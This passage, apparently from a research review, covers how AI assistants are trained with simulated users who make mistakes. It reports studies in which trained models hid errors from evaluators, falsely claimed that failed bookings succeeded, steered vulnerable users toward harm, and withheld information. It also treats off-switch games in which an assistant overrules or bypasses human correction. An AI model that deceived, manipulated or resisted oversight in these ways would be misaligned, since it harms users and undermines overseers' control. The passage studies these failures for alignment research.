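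Phan and colleagues chose which behaviours to teach by having GPT-5.6 look for uncooperative users in ThoughtTrace, starting from a list of 16 categories, and then merge the results into 13. The table compares these 13 categories with the three kinds of mistake.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden evaluation criteria | Judges the answer by a standard they never stated | Misstated goal, if the standard is part of what they want |
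| Incremental goalpost shifting | Adds or tightens requirements after the assistant has made progress | None if the goal changed, otherwise a late correction |
| Clarification noncooperation | Refuses to answer a question, or answers only part of it | None |
| Infeasibility persistence | Keeps asking for something after learning that it is unavailable | Possibly a false belief |
| Underspecified-then-blames | Leaves out information, then blames the assistant for not guessing it | Often a misstated goal |
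| Abrupt intent switching | Moves to another goal before finishing with the last one | None |
| Artificial constraint stacking | Adds restrictions that rule out the proposed solution | None if the goal changed, otherwise a late correction |
| Fabricated or false premise | Presents something untrue as fact | False belief, unless it is a lie |
| Impatient low-signal pressure | Complains without saying what to fix | None |
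| Unresolved thread abandonment | Drops a request before it is resolved | None |
| Self-contradiction | Conflicts with an earlier statement without acknowledging it | Contradiction |
| Request overloading | Packs many demands into one message | None |
| Belittling or entitled pressure | Insults or pressures the assistant | None |

Hidden criteria accounted for 41 per cent of the cases found, and goalpost shifting, the next most common, for 13 per cent. These figures depend on GPT-5.6's judgment and the categories it started with, so they are not reliable estimates of how people generally behave, but they suggest that omissions deserve priority. Ordinary conversation logs aren't enough, because a user may reveal a hidden criterion only when explaining their thoughts.

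To teach the behaviours, Phan and colleagues used customer-support cases with recorded facts and policies. In two-thirds of the practice conversations, they assigned the simulator one of the 13 behaviours, and in the rest it behaved normally. A false premise had to contradict a recorded fact, and withheld information had to be something the customer knew. A language model then gave the simulator four scores, which formed the reward

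r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5.

Here *e* measures whether the behaviour occurred, *p* whether it came at a suitable moment, *n* whether it seemed natural, and *c* whether the simulator kept to the facts of the case. The reward was halved if the simulator described its behaviour instead of acting it out, for example by announcing what a frustrated customer would do next. The 9-billion-parameter version did this in 41 per cent of its conversations at first, but training largely fixed it.

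The reward puts little weight on consistency with the recorded facts. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a simulator with perfect scores for the other three qualities and zero for consistency still gets a reward of 0.9. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward doesn't guarantee consistency with every fact. A designer training a simulator to play a traveller with false beliefs could instead give no reward when an unplanned error changes the facts.

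### Agents trained with MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B agent with either GPT-5.5 or the larger version of MIMESIS as the user. They then tested it in eight environments with nine simulators it had not encountered in training. The untrained agent had a mean score of about 18.5, compared with 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.54 after training with MIMESIS. The MIMESIS-trained agent outscored the GPT-5.5-trained agent with all nine simulators.

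An agent with a mean score of 31.09 also trained with MIMESIS, but with added coaching. After each conversation, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and wrote advice on how the agent could have replied better. Training then reinforced the parts of the agent's reply that seemed more likely given this advice. The further gain of 1.56 points therefore comes from the coaching, not from a better simulated user.

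Replacing GPT-5.5 helped more in some environments than in others. Averaged over the nine simulators, scores rose from 6.3 to 20.5 in FunctionGym, but only from 14.1 to 15.6 in the customer-service environment based on τ-bench and from 13.3 to 13.8 in a travel environment. Those small gains are more relevant than the overall average to someone building a travel assistant.

The paper's appendix states that transfer to people "remains untested". All nine test users were language models, which may share habits that people don't have. The result is good evidence that agents trained with MIMESIS cope better with unfamiliar simulators, but only indirect evidence that they would help people more.

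### Human mistakes or human manner

None of these experiments isolates the effect of mistakes. The fine-tuned user of Suh and colleagues differs from the role-played ones in message length, typing errors, punctuation and mood. It also stops at suitable points, whereas the role-played users almost never end a conversation. MIMESIS differs from GPT-5.5 in similar ways. Any of these differences could have improved the assistants, even if the simulated users had been right about everything.

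The study of evolved personas is evidence that a realistic manner might be enough to produce some of the benefit. Its simulated users had the same goals and facts as the ordinary ones, so if its agent really is more careful with people, simulated false beliefs are probably not the reason. The image assistant trained by M R and colleagues also supports this view, because it learned to ask people better questions by practising with a truthful user who left things out.

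One comparison by Suh and colleagues comes a little closer to testing the instruction to make mistakes. Their role-played user with real first messages had this instruction in every conversation, while the version with varied traits had it only in some, because the other traits replaced the standard instructions. On WildBench, the assistant trained with varied traits won 51.0 per cent of the time (plus or minus 2.8), so having the instruction in every conversation gave no detectable advantage. But the replacement traits included frequent typing errors and impatience, so this comparison doesn't isolate the instruction's effect either.

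Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS with and without the 13 behaviours. The behaviours made the simulator more human-like on all three benchmarks used for this comparison, raising its score from 73.9 to 80.2 on the one based on τ-bench. However, the team didn't train agents with the version that lacked the behaviours. Doing so would show whether the behaviours help an agent learn, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of mistakes, because many of the 13 aren't mistakes. The team also didn't report how often the simulated users showed each behaviour while the agents were training.

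A direct test would use the two-state construction to change only the simulated travellers' beliefs and keep their manner the same. One assistant would practise with travellers whose beliefs about flights and fares are always true, and another with travellers who are sometimes wrong. The same fine-tuned model would write the messages for both groups, and a program would check that each message matched the assigned belief. If the second assistant were better at correcting real people's false beliefs, and no worse at serving people who were right, the difference would be due to the simulated mistakes.

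## Scoring the assistant on the principal's real goal or on the principal's approval

An assistant that practises with mistaken principals learns to correct people only if correcting them earns more reward than leaving them mistaken. Suppose the traveller orders the Saturday flight at once, believing they can get the €90 back if their plans change. The assistant can book it without comment or first point out that the fare is non-refundable. If it speaks up, the traveller withdraws the order, the assistant asks when they have to arrive, and the traveller pays €240 for the afternoon flight instead.

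Suppose simulated travellers give a thumbs up or down as soon as the assistant books a ticket. Ninety per cent approve of the silent booking, which was quick and cheap. Only 70 per cent approve after the correction, which brought bad news and cost them another €150. Silence earns 0.9 on average and correction earns 0.7, so training favours silence. If the environment instead awards 1 if the traveller lands in Lisbon by seven on Friday and 0 otherwise, silence earns 0 and correction earns 1.

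The same traveller would be furious a week later, when the airline refused the refund. Approval is a bad reward here because the traveller gives it while still holding the false belief.

### Accurate and mistaken principals under each reward

| Principal | Scored on approval | Scored on the hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The assistant learns to do what the principal asks, which both pleases and serves them | It learns much the same, and gets no practice at correcting anyone |
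| Mistaken | It learns to leave false beliefs alone when they keep the principal happy, and perhaps to encourage them | It learns to find and correct false beliefs, or to object to everything if no principal in training is ever right |

Scoring the assistant on the principal's real goal or on the principal's approval makes little difference while the principal is accurate, but the two rewards teach opposite behavior when the principal is mistaken. Adding realistic false beliefs to a simulator and then scoring on approval gives the assistant practice at exploiting those beliefs. The resulting assistant could be worse than one that never trained with a mistaken principal.

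OpenAI had a related problem with real users and had to withdraw an overly flattering update to its chatbot. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), the company blamed a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

Researchers disagree about how much of this tendency, known as sycophancy, comes from training on approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on people's preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are already over-represented among the model's high-reward replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly earlier, when the model learns from general text and example answers. Both can be true, since sycophancy can start early and grow during preference training. But if most of it starts early, a better reward will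 not by itself remove the sycophancy the model already has.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An assistant can mislead a principal who was accurate at first. If the traveller can't see whether the airline accepted the booking, the assistant can create a false belief by claiming that it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for programs that learn from an evaluator's comparisons. The evaluator sees only logs of the program's work, forms beliefs about what happened, and tends to prefer the log that suggests the higher reward. The program then learns to make its work look as good as possible to the evaluator.

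In one example, a program installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install a toolkit that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The program can also switch off error messages, which keeps a failure out of the log. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5, and the toolkit installs successfully half the time. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the program stopped after installing the driver or hid a failure.

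| What the program does | Real value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the toolkit and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the toolkit and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors looks best because the evaluator allows for the possibility that a silent log is harmless. A hidden failure is worth −5 in total, but the evaluator averages that with the value of the harmless case, 1, and arrives at −2. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the program looks better than the best policy does and the evaluator overestimates it by more. With these values, hiding errors stops looking best only when the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

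A suspicious evaluator can cause trouble too. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. The program should stop after the driver. Stopping there is worth 1, but the evaluator estimates it at −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator estimates that correctly. The program therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. This is *overjustification*, in which the program gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it. An assistant would do something similar if it pasted every fare rule into the chat to prove that it had checked them.

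Lang and colleagues consider the case where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, the policy that looks best to the evaluator isn't actually the best, and the best policy doesn't look best. They prove that the policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Training can correct for what the evaluator couldn't see if the designer knows what the evaluator believes. This correction led to the best policy in three of four small simulated tests. In the other test, the program kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages are on or off, so the evaluator's comparisons fit a reward that favours turning the messages off just as well as one that doesn't. A training environment that stores the real state avoids this ambiguity because it can check directly whether the installation failed.

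### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to manipulate and deceive when trained on feedback from simulated users. They placed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, in 28 settings that involved emotional support, bookings, advice on risky choices, or politics. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Each round of training reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth.

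In the booking settings, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. They tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of booking, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong.

For the emotional-support settings, Williams and colleagues also created a mixed population in which most users gave good ratings for sound advice, but a minority gave good ratings when the model encouraged their harmful habits. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and to treat everyone else properly.

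The model had a short description of each user, with clues to how easily that user was led. But in a version where half the users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to target them even when the descriptions differed only in favourite colour. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with the users who rewarded this and 20 per cent of those with the others.

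An average over all users would barely reveal behaviour aimed at 2 per cent of them, and the trained models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A designer who scores the assistant on approval therefore can't assume that a few mistaken principals will do little harm.

Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, and their booking tool always failed, which is unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. The booking result is still the more worrying one for ordinary assistants, because anyone who can't see the error, not just a gullible minority, will be pleased to hear that the booking went through.

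Scoring on the hidden goal removes the reward for claiming that a failed booking succeeded, but only if the simulation runs for long enough. If it ends when the booking fails, an honest assistant and a lying one score the same, because both leave the traveller without a ticket. If it continues, the scores can differ, because a traveller who knows the booking failed can phone the airline instead of going to the airport without a ticket.

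### Rating the assistant after the consequences

Another option is to keep approval as the reward but delay it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called hindsight simulation. A simulated customer talks to a shop assistant and decides what to buy, but rates the assistant only after a language model has simulated the outcome. Because the outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, raising false hopes no longer improves its rating.

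In the main test, the customer needs a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and chooses among three products. Only the assistant can see the full list of features. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scores 1.

When simulated customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. When customers rated the assistant in hindsight instead, satisfaction and real value rose together.

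Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, half of whom used each one. Participants rated the assistant after making their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and then the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Mean result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
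|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those could not have told which assistant was misleading its customers. The differences in the other three rows were statistically significant (p < .001 for each).

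This is good evidence that the timing of feedback affects how well an assistant serves real people, though the task was narrow. Liang and colleagues gave participants their requirements, and participants chose questions from a short menu and received prewritten answers. Participants who bought nothing also learned nothing new before their second rating, so they could not discover that they would have been glad to own a product. An assistant that talks people out of buying, like the booking model that talked users out of booking, might still avoid a bad rating.

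A designer who has recorded the customer's requirement and the product's features can calculate the value of a purchase without asking anyone. Hindsight ratings are more useful when a person could recognize a bad outcome, such as a holiday that wasn't restful, but nobody can write a formula for it.

### Objections to scoring on the hidden goal

To score the assistant on the principal's real goal, someone has to write that goal down. This is easier in simulation than in life because the designer chooses the goal before the principal says anything. Laidlaw and colleagues store the blueprint of a house, and suggest that a set of tests could play the same role for a programming task. M R and colleagues reward the recovery of details they hid, and Suh and colleagues give their judges a summary of the user's intent that the assistant never sees.

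Writing the goal down completely is harder. If the stored goal includes only the deadline, an assistant that books a €900 business-class seat scores as well as one that books the €240 flight. The designer has misstated the goal, as the engineer who forgot about lava did. Asking the simulated traveller for approval won't necessarily help, since the simulator may not have been given the traveller's budget either. People are more likely to notice what is missing if they read a sample of the highest-scoring conversations alongside the real facts.

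Scoring many goals also requires a language model as judge, and the judge can be wrong. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how reward models trained on human preferences learn to give higher scores to replies that mirror the user's views. An assistant can learn to exploit such a bias, so Suh and colleagues used different judges for training and for their main benchmark.

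Williams and colleagues tried using GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking settings, the judge could see the tool's errors and was told that hiding them from the user was deceptive. The trained model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the judge often missed.

However, their judge only filtered the conversations, and the reward was still the user's approval, so training still rewarded any way of winning approval that the judge let through. If the reward instead depends on booking a valid ticket for a flight that lands by seven, the assistant gains nothing by talking the traveller out of the trip. A program can check the airline's records for that ticket without a judge. Where a judge is unavoidable, it should be given the principal's hidden goal and the real state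 of the environment, so that it doesn't have to rely on the assistant's account.

A more basic objection is that people may want an assistant to follow their stated wish even when it serves them badly. An adult is entitled to take the Saturday flight even if it means missing the appointment. *Position* (2026) stresses the opposite danger, that an assistant optimized for short-term approval can work against a person's long-term interests. It describes conversations in which a chatbot's supportive language helped confirm a user's delusions.

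The best reply is to include the person's right to choose in the goal. If the traveller learns that the flight leaves on Saturday and that the ticket is non-refundable, and still wants it, the environment can count that booking as a success. The assistant is then rewarded for supplying the facts and doing what the traveller decides. This works when the mistake is a false belief, but it doesn't settle when the assistant should overrule a traveller who knows all the facts and still chooses against the stored goal.

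A designer should be wary of letting the assistant answer that question by appealing to the person's deeper interests. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models reason in writing before replying, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being.

### Withholding information for the person's own good

Scoring an assistant on the principal's real goal, and not on feedback, removes its incentive to deceive the principal as a rater. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games, which score the assistant this way, therefore remove the incentive to deceive. But the principal also makes decisions, and an assistant that shares the principal's goal may still score higher by controlling what the principal sees.

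*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies when this happens. An assistant interferes with observation if its action gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world. In one example, a person picks a version of a program from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions will work on the person's computer. If the assistant can't speak, the best it can do is remove the versions that won't work. An assistant may also disguise an option to learn the person's preferences from their choice. These reasons for interfering disappear if both sides can tell each other everything without effort, but Emmons and colleagues point out that real communication takes effort and can go wrong.

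The person's irrationality is still a reason even when neither side has private information. Suppose someone must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the person expects the better setting to be worth 4. The person chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

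With the summary, the person always sees a choice between 4 and 0. They choose correctly 98.2 per cent of the time and earn 0.982 × 4 = 3.93 on average. With the manual, they choose correctly 99.9 per cent of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73.1 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, so they earn (0.999 × 7 + 0.731 × 1)/2 = 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore does better by withholding the manual. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β there is some game in which the best assistant withholds information for this reason.

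Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread. In the formula, though, the errors come from the small difference in value between the options, not from the manual's length. A real person who reads that one setting is slightly better will probably choose it. An assistant that practises with Boltzmann-rational principals could therefore learn to withhold details that real people would use well. They call for work with other models of human behaviour and for tests with people.

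In another simulation, a person chooses among five products, each with a value equal to the sum of two qualities. The person sees one quality of every product, while the assistant sees the other quality of two products and can hide products from the person. When the person chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four of the five, effectively making the choice itself. As the person becomes more rational, hiding products loses more value. Training an assistant against simulated principals who are very bad at choosing therefore gives it a reason to choose for them.

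A hidden-goal reward can favour lying. If the assistant falsely tells an impatient traveller that the Saturday flight has sold out, the traveller takes the afternoon flight and lands by seven, so the assistant scores 1. To prevent this, a program could check the assistant's factual claims against the simulation's real state and give no reward for a conversation that contains a false claim.

Withholding is harder to penalize, because every useful answer leaves something out. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they are restricting information and let people override the restriction. For example, the assistant could show only the afternoon flight and add, "I've hidden two cheaper flights that land after seven. Do you want to see them?"

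## When the simulated mistakes are too many or of the wrong kind

An assistant learns from simulated principals how often to doubt the person it is helping and which mistakes to suspect. Scoring it on how well it serves the principal's hidden goal makes it good at helping those simulated principals. The same habits can harm real people if they make mistakes less often, more often or of different kinds.

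### The wrong error rate

Suppose an assistant loses 1 point for asking a traveller to confirm a booking, because asking takes up the traveller's time, and 10 points for acting on a misstated goal. Confirmation always reveals a misstatement, and nothing else does. If a share *p* of requests are misstatements, an assistant that acts without asking loses 10*p* points on average, so asking is better only when *p* is above 10 per cent.

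| Misstatements in training | What the assistant learns | Cost per task if people err 5% of the time | Cost per task if people err 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Act at once | 0.5 | 3 |
| 30% | Always ask | 1 | 1 |

An assistant trained with simulated principals who err 30 per cent of the time loses half a point more per task than it needs to when it works with people who err 5 per cent of the time. If it is instead trained at a 5 per cent error rate and used with people who err 30 per cent of the time, it loses 3 points per task by not asking, when it would have lost 1 by asking.

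With these point values, needless questions waste at most 1 point per task, while acting too readily can waste up to 9. A designer who doesn't know the real mistake rate should therefore prefer a simulator that errs slightly too often. But this advice depends on the questions revealing mistakes. If they reveal only half, perhaps because people who face a question at every booking stop reading it, asking is worthwhile only when the mistake rate is above 20 per cent. If the traveller confirms every time because of a false belief, asking is never worthwhile.

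People also differ in how often they make mistakes. If half of them err 5 per cent of the time and half 30 per cent, an assistant that always asks loses 1 point per task, and one that always acts loses an average of 1.75. An assistant that knows which kind of person it is serving can act for the first group and ask the second, which reduces the average loss to 0.75. To learn this, it must practise with both kinds and remember each principal's earlier tasks, just as the *Overcooked* agents needed partners of varied skill.

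### When a mistaken principal says stop

An assistant that expects many mistakes may also stop listening to corrections. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest case, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to both the robot and the person.

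Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise, and only the person can tell which. Acting at once earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. A person who never errs allows only the good actions, so deferring to them earns 7. If the person misjudges the action with probability ε, deferring earns

0.7 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × 10 × ε = 7 − 10ε.

Deferring is better than acting only if ε is below 30 per cent. More generally, if the robot is right with probability *q*, and *q* is at least one half, deferring is better only when ε is below 1 − *q*, meaning the person errs less often than the robot would. A robot that is 95 per cent sure it is right will therefore overrule anyone who errs more than 5 per cent of the time.

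For any beliefs about the action's value U, the advantage of deferring is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of U should defer only to a perfectly rational person. If the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

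Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of permission rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. Uncertainty strengthens the case for deferring, but only if permission depends on the action's value. If someone allows 70 per cent of actions regardless of their value, the robot learns nothing about an action's value from their decision. In the example, deferring to them would earn 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, less than the 4 it would earn by acting.

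The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 0.05 misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 38 per cent of the time, but one worth +50 or −50 only 8 per cent of the time. A simulated principal that errs 38 per cent of the time regardless of the stakes would teach the assistant to overrule people in important cases, where they may be most careful.

Suppose simulated principals err 40 per cent of the time and real people err 10 per cent of the time. In training, deferring earns a reward of 3 and acting earns 4, so the assistant learns to overrule its principals. With real people, overruling still earns 4, but deferring would earn 6. Similarly, the models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained only to resist persuasion almost stopped accepting corrections.

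Later work has relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds messages between a boundedly rational person and the AI. It finds that uncertainty about the person's preferences is still necessary for the AI to leave its off switch alone, and that the cost of sending messages changes the best strategy.

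### Obedience under a wrong model

In the off-switch game, the robot's beliefs are correct. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when those beliefs are wrong. In the paper's repeated game, a person orders an action in each round, and the robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants. It then takes the action that is best according to that estimate, which may differ from the order.

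With a correct model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The more irrational the person, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn the person's goal, because their orders are noisier.

The results change when the robot's list of what people might care about is incomplete. Suppose the assistant thinks travellers care only about price and arrival time, and a traveller orders a flight that costs more and lands later because it is direct. No weighting of price and arrival time makes this the best flight, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake and books a different flight. In simulations, robots whose lists left out concerns obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose lists included irrelevant concerns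 obeyed too much, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

The variety of simulated principals' hidden goals therefore matters as well as their error rate. If every simulated traveller cares only about price and time, every order for a direct flight in training is an error, and the assistant learns to correct it. Adding travellers with unusual but real wishes teaches the assistant that a strange order may be what the person wants.

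Milli and colleagues also suggest a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order were its only evidence. A robot that picks the goal that makes that order most likely should nearly always pass. If it often fails, its list of goals is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, the test improved results when the robot's model left out something the person cared about, and did no harm when nothing was missing.

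Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the test can miss other faults. Suppose an assistant can't tell the refundable version of a ticket from the non-refundable one. It will correctly predict "buy the ticket" every time and pass the test, then keep buying the wrong version.

Carey's main example concerns a faulty reward. A robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on the person's goal. In 10 per cent of games, a programming error reverses a sign, so that the loss of 50 looks like a gain of 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says. It therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the robot can gain in any game. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot believes the risky action is good under either goal,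 so an order to stop tells it nothing that would change its decision.

If the designer hard-codes obedience to the order to switch off, the person can ask for the safe action and switch the robot off when it does anything else. This earns 1 in the 90 per cent of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The protection disappears if the robot can take a route where the switch doesn't work.

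### Making deference a rule

These results support making deference independent of the error rate. The booking software could give the traveller the final say, whatever the assistant has learned, by requiring their approval before issuing a ticket and cancelling any pending purchase when they say stop. The assistant would then learn only what to ask and explain from the simulated mistakes.

Such a rule can lower the payoff. With a person who errs 40 per cent of the time, deferring in the earlier example earns 3, while overruling them earns 4 if the assistant is right 70 per cent of the time. But if the assistant is right only half the time, acting alone earns 0 and deferring earns 5 − 4 = 1. The rule therefore protects against an assistant that is wrong about its own reliability, which is hard to rule out when its confidence comes from a simulator.

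The off-switch game also leaves out a conversational assistant's option to explain before deferring. If learning that a ticket is non-refundable cuts the traveller's error rate from 40 to 10 per cent, explaining and then deferring earns 6, which is more than overruling the traveller earns. The assistant can discover this only if its simulated principals respond to good explanations.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) takes a middle course by extending the off-switch game to many situations where the AI chooses whether to act or ask. The AI's incentive to allow oversight comes from rewards learned in the game, without built-in uncertainty about what the person wants. A designer can control deference directly, but the AI still has to learn to defer, so errors in the rewards could undermine its deference. A hard-coded rule avoids this problem only if, as Carey recommends, it sits in a small module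 that engineers can verify, and if the system has no incentive to remove or bypass it.

### Advice that people follow only halfway

When the person makes the final decision, the simulator can also be wrong about whether they will take the assistant's advice. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that ideal advice can leave people who may not take it worse off than no advice.

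In their example, a person can go left and receive 0.5, or go right and face a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The ideal plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced person would choose at random at the second step, so on their own they sensibly go left.

Now an assistant suggests going right each time, and the person accepts each suggestion with probability α. With probability 1 − α they ignore the first suggestion and receive 0.5. Otherwise they reach the second choice, where they accept with probability α and earn 1, or choose at random and earn 0 on average. The expected result is

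(1 − α)/2 + α².

At α = 0.25 this is 0.44, less than the person would have earned alone. The advice helps only if the person accepts more than half of the suggestions. If the person accepts fewer than half, the assistant should suggest going left, because the person is likely to abandon the better plan at its most dangerous point.

Dieckow and Murena also simulated people finding their way across a grid. The assistant's results fell most when it greatly overestimated how often people would accept its advice. An assistant that estimated each person's habits during the task did much better than one that always suggested the ideal move, at least when people accepted 30 per cent of suggestions or fewer. Dieckow and Murena did not test this with real people, but the example still shows that an assistant trained with a simulated principal that follows every suggestion can learn to recommend plans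 that work only if the person carries them through.

### Mistakes of the wrong kind

A simulator can have the right error rate and still train an assistant to make the wrong correction. Suppose simulated travellers always name a budget €50 below the most they can pay. An assistant trained with them learns to add €50, so when a real traveller says €150 and that is their real limit, the assistant books a €190 flight. An assistant trained with travellers who stated their limits accurately would have stayed within the budget. Chan and colleagues found that observers who assume the wrong bias face the same danger.

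Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm can't work out both people's goals and their biases from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner *p*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. For any reward and any pattern of behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward.

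Take a traveller who always books the cheapest flight and keeps missing appointments. All of these explanations predict the same bookings:

| What the traveller wants | How the traveller chooses |
|---|---|
| To arrive on time and save money | Looks only at the price |
| To save money | Chooses perfectly |
| To spend as much as possible | Always picks the worst option for that goal |
| Nothing in particular | Books the cheapest flight out of habit |

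More observations can't help, because the observer in the proof already knows the person's behaviour and environment perfectly. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, there is some possible reward for which its regret (the value it loses compared with the best policy) is at least half the worst possible regret.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the planner. An explanation in which the person wants nothing is close to the shortest possible, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as short as the true one, but with the opposite goal. These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true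 explanation is longer than the trivial ones, and support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are.

To infer what people want from their behavior, an observer needs normative assumptions, such as the assumption that people usually get roughly what they want. The designer of a simulated principal makes these assumptions by writing down its hidden goal. Training can't show whether they are true of real people, because it rewards the assistant for acting as if they are.

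### Learning biases when some goals are known

A model can learn people's biases from data if some of their goals are known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people walking through grids that contained good and bad squares. Some were rational, some planned only a short way ahead, some misjudged probabilities, and some discounted the future inconsistently. They tested each type with and without random noise.

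In their main method, the researchers first train a neural network on 7,000 examples with known goals, so that it learns how a person turns goals into actions. They then hold the network fixed and search for the goal that best explains each of 1,000 other examples. A second method uses no examples with known goals. It starts with a network that plans almost perfectly, then adjusts the network and the estimated goals together.

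The table shows the share of the highest possible reward that an ideal planner earned when it pursued the inferred goals. The figures in each column are averages over six types of people.

| How the method models people | People without random noise | People with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect choices | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned with known goals | 87% | 92% |
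| Network, learned without known goals | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes perfect choices | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural planner's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases when people's choices contain no random noise. In that case, learning the biases was no better than assuming perfect choices, and the exact planner beat every network. A person with a mild bias often still reaches the best square, which reveals the goal anyway. Learning helped a great deal when choices were noisy. For noisy people who discounted the future inconsistently, the network trained with known goals earned about 99 per cent, compared with 74 to 77 per cent for the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

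When the goals were unknown, the method needed the near-perfect starting point. Without it, the method earned about 3 per cent, because nothing prevented the strange explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

A designer can know real people's goals by assigning them. For example, participants told to reach Lisbon by seven can look for flights themselves, and a model can learn how their requests differ from that goal. This method assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in the assigned tasks as in the tasks the assistant will help with, but mistakes in booking flights may not reliably predict mistakes in fixing software. People may also describe an assigned goal more completely than one of their own.

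### How far a small error can move the inferred goal

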